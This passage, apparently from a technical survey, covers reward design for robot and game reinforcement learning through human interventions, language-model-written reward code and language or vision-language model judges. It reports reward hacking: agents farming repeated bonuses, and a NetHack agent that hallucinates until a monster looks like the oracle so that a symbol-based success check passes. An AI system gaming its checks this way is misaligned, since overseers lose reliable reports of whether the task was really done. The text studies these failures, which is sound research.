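|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 |
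| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | Not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 → 3.8 |

Across the 12 individual tasks, imitation succeeded in an average of 49.7% of trials and HIL-SERL in 100%. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a method with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The speed gain comes from discounting, which favours early success.

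Without demonstrations or interventions, the robot never succeeded on any of three tasks chosen for closer study. With 200 demonstrations and no interventions, it succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting the memory card, 0% at fitting the dashboard and 100% at flipping the object. The two tasks that require continual adjustment on contact therefore needed live correction, but flipping didn't. On the flipping task, more demonstrations didn't improve plain behavior cloning, which succeeded 47% of the time with 20 and 46% with 200.

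The team warns against repeatedly taking over from the robot for long stretches that end in success. The value estimates then become too high, especially early in training, because the states where the robot was failing appear to lead to success. The team varied the starting conditions only modestly and trained a policy from scratch for each task, so the results don't show that a trained policy would work in another room.

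### What an intervention means

HIL-SERL learns from the operator's actions but does not directly use the operator's decision to take over. Three methods from 2026 do, and they make different assumptions about what that decision means.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat an intervention as a sign that the robot's previous action was bad. Success adds 10 points to the reward, and an intervention subtracts 1 from the step just before it. This penalty depends on when the operator intervenes, so the team measured how consistent that timing was. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The same failure can therefore lead to a penalty on different actions.

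GAINS deals with this by predicting a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. It then samples several actions and picks the one with the highest predicted average over its worst outcomes. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher overall average, 4.5, but it averages only 2.1 over the worst 70% of outcomes, a cut-off the team used, so GAINS picks the second.

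*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats an intervention as evidence against the actions before it, but applies the correction to up to ten of the robot's actions, which cover the last second at ten actions per second. It lowers the value of those actions relative to a *reference action*, which a separate policy trained on successful human behaviour produces. It also uses the same human data to set a minimum value for the reference action, giving the robot an early estimate of how promising each stage of a long task is. A "fence" keeps the robot's choices near actions that people have taken in similar states, and within it the robot picks the action with the highest estimated value.

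For Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, an intervention is a preference: in this state, the operator's action a_p is better than the action a_w that the robot was about to take. The robot's policy then changes to reduce

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a-a_p\rVert-\lVert \tilde a-a_w\rVert\big)$$

where ã is the action the policy now proposes. This pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The weight β(s) is close to zero in states unlike those where people intervened. Where they did intervene, its target is higher if the operator's action has a higher estimated value than the policy's. The target never gets close to zero there, however. With a reward of at most 1, the two values can differ by about 1 in either direction, which keeps the target between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. The operator's old preference keeps some influence even after the robot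 has found something better.

| Method | Assumed meaning of an intervention | If the operator is late | If the operator's action is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | This is the right action | The data still shows a way to recover | The policy copies it |
| HIL-SERL | This is another attempt to evaluate | The robot's mistakes can share the credit for a rescue | The reward can show that another action is better |
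| GAINS | The previous action was bad | The penalty falls on the wrong step; predicting a range of returns limits the harm | The method doesn't copy it |
| ReF-HIL | The last ten or so actions were worse than a reference | The correction misses mistakes more than a second old | The fence may keep the robot near it |
| OHP-RL | This action is better than the one the robot proposed | The comparison is still valid, because both actions belong to the same state | The pull towards it weakens but doesn't disappear |

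### Inconsistent and poor interventions

Mo and colleagues tested the effect of poor interventions. A robot had to move a bag of sand, and the operators normally steered it back towards a good path. In a second version, they only moved it away from danger, without helping it towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of SiLRI, an earlier method that partly imitates the operator's actions, fell from 66% to 30%. Treating the interventions as preferences, as OHP-RL does, made the drop less than half as large.

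The evidence on inconsistent timing is less direct, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues never varied how inconsistent the operators were. GAINS reached 94% success in a simulated task of arranging boxes, well ahead of HIL-SERL and of RLIF, which uses the same kind of penalty but predicts only an average return. It also reached over 90% on two real tasks within an hour. In the box task, removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4%, while removing a change to the loss designed for large, rare rewards lowered it by 30.7%, so much of the advantage may have little to do with timing. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrective actions. On the two easier simulated tasks, where those corrections were reliable, a method that relies on imitation did as well as GAINS and learned faster.

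ReF-HIL suggests that keeping an agent close to its teacher's actions can hold it back when it could outperform the teacher. On a cable-routing task, Luo, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the reference action, even inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, the robot with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time and still needed help, while the one without it succeeded 90% of the time with no interventions. Each figure comes from a single training run. The fence itself can also hurt performance. Removing it raised success on a gear-assembly task from 95% to 100% and let the robot finish in about half the time, although it lowered success on cable routing by 18.3 percentage points.

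Across five real tasks, ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials, compared with 0% to 16.7% for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL's low scores are surprising because it scored 100% in its own tests, including on a similar plug-insertion task. The ReF-HIL team had adapted the HIL-SERL code to its own robot. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, less time than most of the original HIL-SERL runs took. The comparison is therefore better evidence that ReF-HIL learns quickly than that HIL-SERL can't learn these tasks. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, HIL-SERL succeeded 98% of the time at pressing a bell, but 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving the sandbag.

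Researchers now also use interventions to fine-tune vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that combines cloning with value learning, and criticizes them for making the robot learn the whole task by reinforcement learning instead of only the difficult part.

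Gradually removing the pressure to imitate may let an agent outperform its demonstrator, but it can also make the agent lose what it learned from the demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the margin loss during training, scores rose in Enduro, where the demonstrations were poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on them.

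## Having a language model write the reward function

Comparisons, demonstrations and interventions take up a person's time on every new task. A large language model can save much of that time by writing the reward as code, using the positions and speeds that a simulator already tracks. People usually write such code by trial and error. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said the resulting rewards were suboptimal. Eureka automates both the writing and the trial and error.

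### Eureka's search loop

Eureka used the language model GPT-4 and the simulator Isaac Gym. One round works like this:

1. A script extracts the parts of the environment's source code that define its state and action variables. GPT-4 receives this code, without any existing reward, and a short description of the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Each returns a total and the separate components behind it, such as closeness to a target and a penalty for spinning too fast.
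3. PPO trains an agent on each function that runs without errors.
4. A *fitness function*, which the designer supplies, scores each trained agent on the actual task.
5. The program sends GPT-4 the best reward function, with a record of how each component and the fitness score changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. Each search had five rounds of up to 16 training runs, so a task could need 400 runs.

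Writing many reward functions at once protects against faulty code. If each function in a batch of 16 has an independent 50% chance of crashing, the chance that they all crash is one in 65,536. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 functions worked. Two rounds of 16, with the second revising the first, produced better reward functions than a single round of 32.

GPT-4 uses the record of components to decide what to revise. A low fitness score alone doesn't show whether the agent ignored the target or avoided moving because the penalty was too large. When Ma and colleagues sent back only the fitness scores, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

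The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. It reports that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine standard Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, or 24 of 29 in total. The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which favoured the humans, but Eureka also had an advantage because it chose its rewards using the same fitness function later used to score the comparison.

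When Eureka started from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch on every task chosen for this test. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

### Where the success measure comes from

Eureka can choose between its candidate reward functions only if someone has already defined the goal in code, as a fitness function. For the robot-hand tasks, this function returned 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka therefore helps when success is easy to detect but hard to reach by chance.

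A fitness function can also leave out things people care about. To teach a simulated humanoid to run, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with a person's written comments on its behaviour. They then showed 20 other people videos of the resulting agent and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with the person's comments, which ran a little more slowly but had a steadier gait.

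Text2Reward (Xie et al., 2024) makes human corrections part of the normal procedure. A language model writes reward code from a task description and a compact summary of the environment. A person watches an agent trained with that code and describes what to change, and the model revises the code. The person doesn't need to read the code or write a success test, but has to be available for every round.

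In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to design reward functions without a person or a success test. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes a written description of the environment instead of its source code. A language model proposes ways to measure success and writes three programs that rank the trained agents. The candidate reward function with the most votes goes into the next round.

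Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. On every task, both systems' rewards did worse on average than the simulator's default reward. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default on three tasks, but Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best one with measures they had written themselves, such as the robot's forward speed. A designer without such a measure would have no equally reliable way to choose among the ten rewards.

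### Reward code for the key-and-door world

Wang, Tang and colleagues, whose goal-only training on MiniGrid appeared earlier, examined why generated rewards fail. They compared a reward function that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt with a version that it revised up to three times. Before each revision, PPO trained an agent on the current function for 500 episodes. The program then sent the model the function's code, the agent's success rate and average reward, and a diagnosis. For example, a high reward with few successes triggered a warning about reward hacking. After the last revision, a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes.

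The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten seeds:

| Task | Goal reward only | One generated function | Refined function | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key to open a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup: unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
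| LavaGap: cross a strip of lava through a gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find a goal across four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

A single generated function did worse than no shaping on DoorKey-5×5, LavaGap and FourRooms, the three tasks in this table where the agent succeeded most often without help. Shaping helps less when the agent already finds the goal, and a badly chosen bonus can still distract it. No method reached a 1% success rate on another task, which requires moving a ball out of the way before unlocking the door.

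### Two ways reward code goes wrong

When Wang and colleagues read the generated functions, they found two common kinds of failure. The first is *reward flooding*, where a small bonus recurs so often that it outweighs the task. This simplified example follows one of the functions for the key-and-door world:

```python
# Pays on every step the agent holds the key
if holding_key and not door_open:
    reward += 0.01
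```

With γ = 0.99, an agent that picks up the key and then stands still for 300 steps collects a discounted bonus of 0.95, almost as much as the maximum reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Another function paid 0.02 for every forward action. Its agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. The repair is to pay once and remember the payment:

```python
if holding_key and not state.get("key_paid", False):
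    reward += 0.2
    state["key_paid"] = True
```

A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which policy is best because it doesn't meet the condition of the potential-based shaping theorem.

The second kind of failure comes from misreading the environment's interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent to its left without moving it. A model that takes it to mean "move left" might write:

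```python
# Wrong: action 0 turns the agent on the spot
if action == 0 and door_x < agent_x:
    reward += 0.05
```

An agent standing to the right of the door can then spin in place and collect the bonus on every step. Other functions used information that the environment didn't provide. These mistakes resulted largely from vague instructions. In a later test, the prompt listed all seven actions and every available variable, and all the accepted functions passed automatic checks for invalid actions and undocumented variables.

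Less often, a bonus was too small to guide the agent, though this was hard to distinguish from other training failures.

One sequence of revisions on the 8×8 grid shows how the loop repairs such code. The first function rewarded the agent once for getting the key and once for opening the door, but also gave it 0.01 for every step it held the key before opening the door. An agent trained on this function succeeded 29% of the time in the short trial. The model removed the repeated bonus and added one for getting further to the right, which raised the success rate to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and door and more rewards for exploring raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and subtracted reward only after 60 steps without movement. An agent trained on it for 3,000 episodes succeeded 99% of the time.

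### What the refinement loop adds

The refined functions had advantages over the single ones, including extra training episodes, more attempts at writing the code and a list of common mistakes in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested these advantages separately.

Longer training explains little of the gain. With the same total of 4,500 episodes, agents on the 8×8 grid succeeded 4.7% of the time with the goal reward alone and 57.9% with a single generated function. More attempts don't explain it either. When the model had only the success rate and average reward to guide improvements to its code, agents succeeded 68.6% of the time on the 8×8 grid and 11.5% on KeyCorridor.

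Adding the list of common mistakes to those numbers helped much more, raising success to 87.6% and 70.7%, still without a diagnosis of the particular function. The full method's further gains of 10 and 16 percentage points could be due to chance.

This list doesn't depend on any training results, so the designer can include it in the first prompt. Wang and colleagues included it in a stricter comparison with three language models. For each of ten seeds, the single function and the refined one had the same instructions and starting code.

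| Language model | DoorKey-8×8, single → refined | KeyCorridor, single → refined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. The test had little power to detect some of the gains, so this doesn't show that refinement is useless. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved the result for four seeds and left six unchanged. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Four changes have 16 possible patterns, and the two most extreme are all gains and all losses, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125. Correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.75.

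A simple search did as well as diagnosis. With Haiku and the fuller prompt, the search generated two reward functions, kept the better one, tried two revisions of it and trained the agent on the best of the four. Like refinement, it used at most four model calls and 4,500 episodes. Its success rate was 98.4% on the 8×8 grid, compared with 94.6% for refinement, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5%. These differences could also be due to chance.

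The 86.7% success rate on KeyCorridor is particularly uncertain. A rerun of the standard method with five seeds reached only 55.2%, while a version without text descriptions of events, such as "opened door", reached 86.8%. The warning about reward hacking may also hurt performance. In a test with three seeds, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because the warning had led the model to rewrite rewards that were working.

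The same warning failed on Hopper, the one-legged robot. That task has no success test, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The warning therefore flagged any function with a high reward as reward hacking, and the model kept removing useful parts of its functions. The final return was 525, compared with 882 from training on the environment's own reward for the same number of episodes. Replacing the warning with one based on changes in return stopped the false alarms but didn't improve the result.

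### Bad code or an unlucky training run?

When an agent fails, the reward code may be bad, or the code may be fine and the training run unlucky. If J is the agent's final performance and f the reward function it trained on, the variance of J has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(J)=\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J\mid f]\big)+\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(J\mid f)\big]$$

The first part measures how much average performance differs between reward functions. The second measures how much performance varies between training runs on the same function. If one function always leads to 100% success and another always to 0%, all the variance comes from the reward code. If both functions lead to success in half of their runs, all the variance comes from training.

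On the 8×8 grid, Wang and colleagues trained agents on one function with ten seeds, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When they kept the seed fixed and used ten different functions, it was 47.5 points. They then trained five functions with the same five seeds on each of four tasks, which gave 25 runs per task:

| Task | Share due to the reward function (95% interval) | Share due to the training seed | Remainder |
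|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100%) | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90%) | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 19% (0–70%) | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63%) | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a function works with some seeds but not others. Only the result for the 8×8 grid is precise enough to act on. On that grid, a designer whose agent fails should try another reward function before repeating the training. Generating three functions, testing each for 500 episodes and training with the best one raised the success rate from 58.3% to 92.3%, without any revisions. On Hopper, the estimates suggest the opposite, and longer training did help more than new reward code.

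### Later searches

Eureka has two weaknesses that later systems try to fix. It always revises the best reward function from the latest round, so a bad round can leave it with a worse starting point than before. Its feedback is also purely numerical, and doesn't distinguish a robot that pushes a box from one that throws it.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem by storing pieces of reward code instead of whole functions. Each piece rewards one aspect of the task, and the final reward is a weighted sum of selected pieces. The weights depend partly on the language model's judgment and partly on how closely each piece's reward followed the agent's performance during training. If every new version falls too far below the best so far, the system returns to the previous collection.

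*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best reward functions found so far and prompts the model in three ways. The model looks for new kinds of reward as an "Explorer", makes cautious changes to the best function as a "Guardian", and combines two good functions as an "Evolver". The first rounds use mostly Explorers, while the last round uses only the other two. In tests on a simulated robot hand, the Explorer's functions scored 4.9 on average and the Guardian's 18.8, so the prompts led to different behaviour.

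*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem. Its system, RDA, divides the instructions into subtasks, and a vision-language model scores each subtask from videos of the trained agents. In one test, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. RDA changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so pushing without both hands earned none of that reward.

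*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) combines memory with video. It stores every attempt, including the failures, in a tree with the attempt's code, training statistics and a description of the agent's behaviour. One model proposes which earlier reward to revise and how, a second criticises the proposal, and a third decides. The method helps when the style of movement matters, because a four-legged robot told to trot can earn reward for moving forward while dragging its hind legs.

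| System | Training runs per task | Result compared with Eureka | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 20 or 40 in a search, the same as for Eureka | Success on 12 tabletop tasks 90% against 87%; on four humanoid tasks, slightly lower success but a score for following instructions of 0.70 against 0.47 | A vision-language model gave the scores for following instructions |
| MLREF | 81, against 80 | Average success on ten two-handed tasks 0.708 against 0.664; average normalised score on seven other tasks 3.29 against 2.14 | Eureka did better on seven of the ten two-handed tasks |
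| R²E | 80, the same as for Eureka | Average normalised score on six tasks 2.49 against 1.46; also ahead on all eight two-handed tasks | The reported spread comes from retraining the single best reward |
| ROOT | Not matched; less training compute than Eureka on the two tasks measured | Average rating for following instructions on seven tasks 4.14 out of 5, against about 3.2 | The reported spread comes from rerunning the selected agent |

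RDA provides the clearest evidence for using video. On two tasks, inserting a charger and moving a package, Lee and colleagues started with Eureka and added RDA's features one at a time. Continuing from the previous round's trained agent raised success from 50% to 55%. Adding video analysis raised success to 83% and the score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing each task into subtasks then raised success to 100%.

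The scores for following instructions need some caution because vision-language models both guided the searches and graded the results, although different models did the grading. The grading models also gave a method called LAPP 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, even though its accuracy was 0% when measured from the robot's foot contacts and movement. Sadikoglu and colleagues therefore asked people to compare ROOT with the other methods on three tasks. People preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than the models' ratings suggest.

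MLREF's advantage on the two-handed tasks comes from three of them: stacking blocks, lifting an object and handling a kettle. On the kettle task, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 44% for Eureka. Eureka was more likely to succeed on the other two-handed tasks.

Scores from different papers aren't comparable. On the Ant running task, Eureka scored 12.35 in tests by Liu and colleagues but 6.59 in tests by Chang and colleagues, who used a different language model. Repeating the training with one selected reward function also doesn't show how much results would vary if the search for a reward function were repeated. Cardenoso and Caarls found large differences between searches, so a system can look better than Eureka after one lucky search.

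Chang and colleagues' tests also suggest dividing a limited number of training runs into more rounds with fewer functions in each. Five rounds of eight functions did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks they tried, despite using 40 training runs instead of 48. On a pen-handling task, the success rate was 75% with five rounds and 65% with three. Going from 80 training runs to 120 raised it only from 90% to 95%.

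### When to choose reward code

Reward code is a good choice when the program can read the variables that define progress, such as whether the agent is holding a key. A simulator provides these variables, but a real robot may have only camera images. Researchers can still train the agent in simulation and transfer it to a real robot. Sadikoglu and colleagues did this with a trotting policy, which kept its diagonal stepping pattern on a physical four-legged robot.

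Training also has to be fast, because each candidate reward function needs its own run. Eureka's 400 runs would take about 27 hours on one graphics processor if each took four minutes, roughly the time needed to train a humanoid to run in Isaac Gym. They would take 600 hours if each took an hour and a half, the time HIL-SERL needed to learn to insert a memory card on a real robot. The language model itself costs little. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 model calls in their comparison of three models cost $9.49.

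The designer also needs a way to measure success that doesn't depend on the generated reward. The faulty code gives a high score to an agent that collects the key bonus forever, and only a separate check on whether the agent reached the goal reveals the problem. If success is easier to recognise in a video than to write as a test, a person can correct the code after watching the agent, as in Text2Reward. RDA and ROOT use a vision-language model in place of the person, so the result depends on how accurate the model's judgments are.

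When these conditions hold, it makes sense to train on the plain goal reward first, because generated bonuses lowered success on some tasks the agent could already do. If that fails, the next step that takes the least effort is to give the language model a full description of the interface and a warning about repeated bonuses, ask it for several reward functions, and test each one briefly. A longer search is worthwhile if none of them works.

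## Having a language or vision-language model judge behaviour

When progress shows only in a camera image or a line of text, a language model or vision-language model can be used in place of reward code to judge it. Researchers turn the model's judgments into a reward in three ways. The model can label pairs of observations, and a small reward model then learns from the labels. It can score behaviour directly while the agent trains. Researchers can also train a model on robot recordings beforehand to output success or progress for many tasks.

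The choice depends mainly on how many judgments the agent needs. An agent may take billions of steps, so calling a large model at each one is too slow. With pair labels, the large model labels a limited number of pairs and a small network scores every step, but each new task needs new labels. A pretrained robot judge needs no labels for a new task if the task, robot and camera resemble its training data. Direct scoring takes the least preparation and suits short episodes.

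### Comparing messages from a game

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used pair labels in the dungeon game NetHack. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. Their method has four steps:

1. An ordinary agent trains for a billion steps to maximise the game score. The program saves 100 of its episodes every 100 million steps and repeats the process with ten seeds.
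2. The program draws 500,000 pairs of observations and sends their messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 writes down what it knows about NetHack, analyses both messages, and picks the first, the second or neither.
3. A small network learns from these labels to score a single message, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. A new agent trains with PPO on this score as an intrinsic reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

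Before the agent receives a score, the program sets the lower half of the scores to zero and divides the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second "The door opens." therefore scores an eighth as much as the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. However often the agent opens doors, the total stays below about 1.2 times the first score. Without this division, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agent had no action for using these items.

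Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score rewards reaching each new dungeon level, so an agent trained on it hurries down and meets monsters it is too weak to fight. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward fought more and survived longer. The scoring rules also reward killing one's own pet, which agents trained on the score did in 99.4% of games and those trained on the intrinsic reward did in 33.4%, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

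The intrinsic reward also helped when the game's reward was sparse. On tasks that rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level, neither agents with the game's reward alone nor agents with a standard novelty bonus ever succeeded, while agents trained with Motif made significant progress on both. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif agents learned faster than those with the novelty bonus but ended with a lower success rate.

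One reason for these gains is that Llama 2 preferred messages that usually come before progress. For example, opening a door has no value in itself, but it may lead to stairs. The reward therefore works somewhat like a value function, and the agent doesn't have to discover for itself that doors are worth opening.

The agent without the game's reward still benefited from it indirectly. The messages came from agents trained on the score, and the usual prompt told Llama 2 to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Neither kind of help seems essential. A prompt with no hints about the game still gave good results, though clearly worse ones. Performance dropped only slightly when Klissarov and colleagues removed messages from episodes that scored above 700, but collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400.

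### An oracle on the first floor

Motif's most striking result turned out to be an exploit. One task rewards the agent only for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif's agents trained with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level.

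Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The success check relied on the displayed symbol, so it marked the task complete.

The loophole was in the environment's reward, but agents trained on that reward alone never found it. The intrinsic reward gave the agent the survival skills to exploit it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the exploit appeared only when they combined the two rewards. When they changed the check to reject hallucinating agents, agents trained with Motif still found the real oracle, but less often.

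The exploit also disappeared when the prompt asked for the same judgment in slightly different words and told Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the oracle. On the ordinary score task, the original and new prompts gave similar results. A harmless-looking edit to a prompt can therefore change the agents' behaviour, and a test on one task may not reveal the difference.

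Deliberate changes to the prompt worked as intended. Compared with the prompt without hints, asking for gold raised the amount collected by 106%, asking for combat raised kills by 150%, and asking for descent raised levels descended by 17%. The combat prompt also made attacking the pet more rewarding, because it asked for fighting without naming an enemy.

### Labelling while the agent learns

Motif needs a varied set of recordings before it can start. Collecting them usually takes an agent that can already make some progress, and designers don't have one when rewards are sparse. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement with ONI, the system they describe in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. A language model running on a separate computer labels messages from the agent's own games while the agent keeps playing.

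In ONI, the agent plays far faster than the language model can label its messages. Over 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. Labelling every step at that speed would take more than five years. ONI sends the newest messages to the model first, and the agent keeps 80% to 95% of its normal speed because it never waits for a label.

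Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the answers into a reward. The simplest stores each message, labelled "helpful" or "unhelpful", and gives a reward of 1 whenever a helpful message reappears. It needs no training, but an unlabelled message gets no reward, even if it differs from a labelled one by a single word. The second trains a classifier on the same labels, which can recognise similar messages. It still gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare treasure, because the labels don't include how helpful a message is. The third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does, and can capture that difference. The system matched Motif on a range of sparse-reward tasks in NetHack without any earlier recordings.

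### Comparing images

RL-VLM-F (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to images. It draws two images from the replay buffer and calls a vision-language model twice, first to describe how each image relates to the task and then to pick the better one. The rest of the loop is the same as with human comparisons. Three systems from 2026 try to make each call more useful.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked for rankings of three, four or five images at once. To learn from a ranking, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The probability of ranking image a above b and b above c is

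$$P(a\succ b\succ c)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the ranking has a probability of 0.49.

A ranking of four images implies six comparisons from one call, but using rankings raised success surprisingly little. Over three tasks, the average success rate was 58% with rankings of four and 55% with single comparisons and the same number of calls. Splitting the rankings into pairs worked about as well as using the full formula, with no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. On opening a drawer, RL-VLM-F had the highest success rate, 92%. With rankings of three, cutting the calls on that task from 728 to 182 lowered success to 49%, and the five runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

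When two images look alike, a vision-language model often can't determine which is better, and the query is wasted. To reduce this waste, *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict the probability that the model will answer, then multiplies it by the question's information gain. Suppose one pair would provide 0.35 bits but has a 20% chance of an answer, while another would provide 0.2 bits and has a 90% chance. The products are 0.07 and 0.18, so SPEAR queries the model about the second pair.

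On the drawer task, SPEAR reached 30% success after 960 questions, compared with 1,640 for RL-VLM-F. The number of usable answers was almost the same, 676 and 729, so nearly all the savings came from avoiding questions that gave no usable answer rather than from asking more informative ones.

SPEAR also starts the agent on reward code that a vision-language model writes, and switches to the learned reward when the agent stops improving. After the switch, it adds periods of random action. In a test on the drawer task, with a program imitating the model's mistakes, the success rate was 25% with neither addition and 88% with both. SPEAR's lead over RL-VLM-F therefore comes partly from better exploration.

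*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) keeps reward code throughout training and adds a learned reward to it. As in Eureka, a language model writes several versions of the code. CoRe runs each version on clips that a vision-language model has already compared, and keeps the version that most often gives the preferred clip more reward. This is much faster than training an agent on each version, as Eureka does, and it can catch behaviour that a success test misses. In a hammering task, rewards chosen by task completion could lead the robot to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

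The learned reward covers what the code leaves out. CoRe also has the vision-language model rate how important each frame in a clip is. Using these ratings as weights raised the correlation between the learned reward and actual progress from 0.56 to 0.77. On seven Meta-World tasks, the code alone gave an average success rate of 83%, the learned reward alone 59%, and the two together 99%. The learned reward did better than the code on folding cloth, where progress is hard to express in code.

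| Comparison | Judge | Meta-World tasks | Success, RL-VLM-F → new method | Questions to the judge, RL-VLM-F → new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of four (Katkuri and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 53% → 58% | 1,456 → 728 calls |
| SPEAR (Wu and colleagues) | InternVL3-78B | 6 | 65% → 89% | 1,640 → 960 to reach 30% on one task |
| CoRe (Ni and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 57% → 99% | 5,000 → 500 labels |

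The rows aren't comparable. RL-VLM-F succeeded at opening a drawer 92% of the time in the first set of tests, 34% in the second and 100% in the third. The two high figures come from set-ups that made the robot arm invisible in the images so that it couldn't hide the drawer, which isn't possible with a physical robot. Katkuri and colleagues also had to try several camera positions before the method worked, and found grasping tasks especially difficult for the judge.

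SPEAR has nevertheless trained a physical robot from scratch, with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model as the judge. Training converged on each of three tasks (opening a drawer, opening a window and pushing a ball) after 500 to 720 comparisons and 3.5 to 5 hours of movement. A person still had to put the object back after every 50 steps, or 250 to 360 times per task. Wu and colleagues don't give success rates for these three policies.

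### Asking for a score

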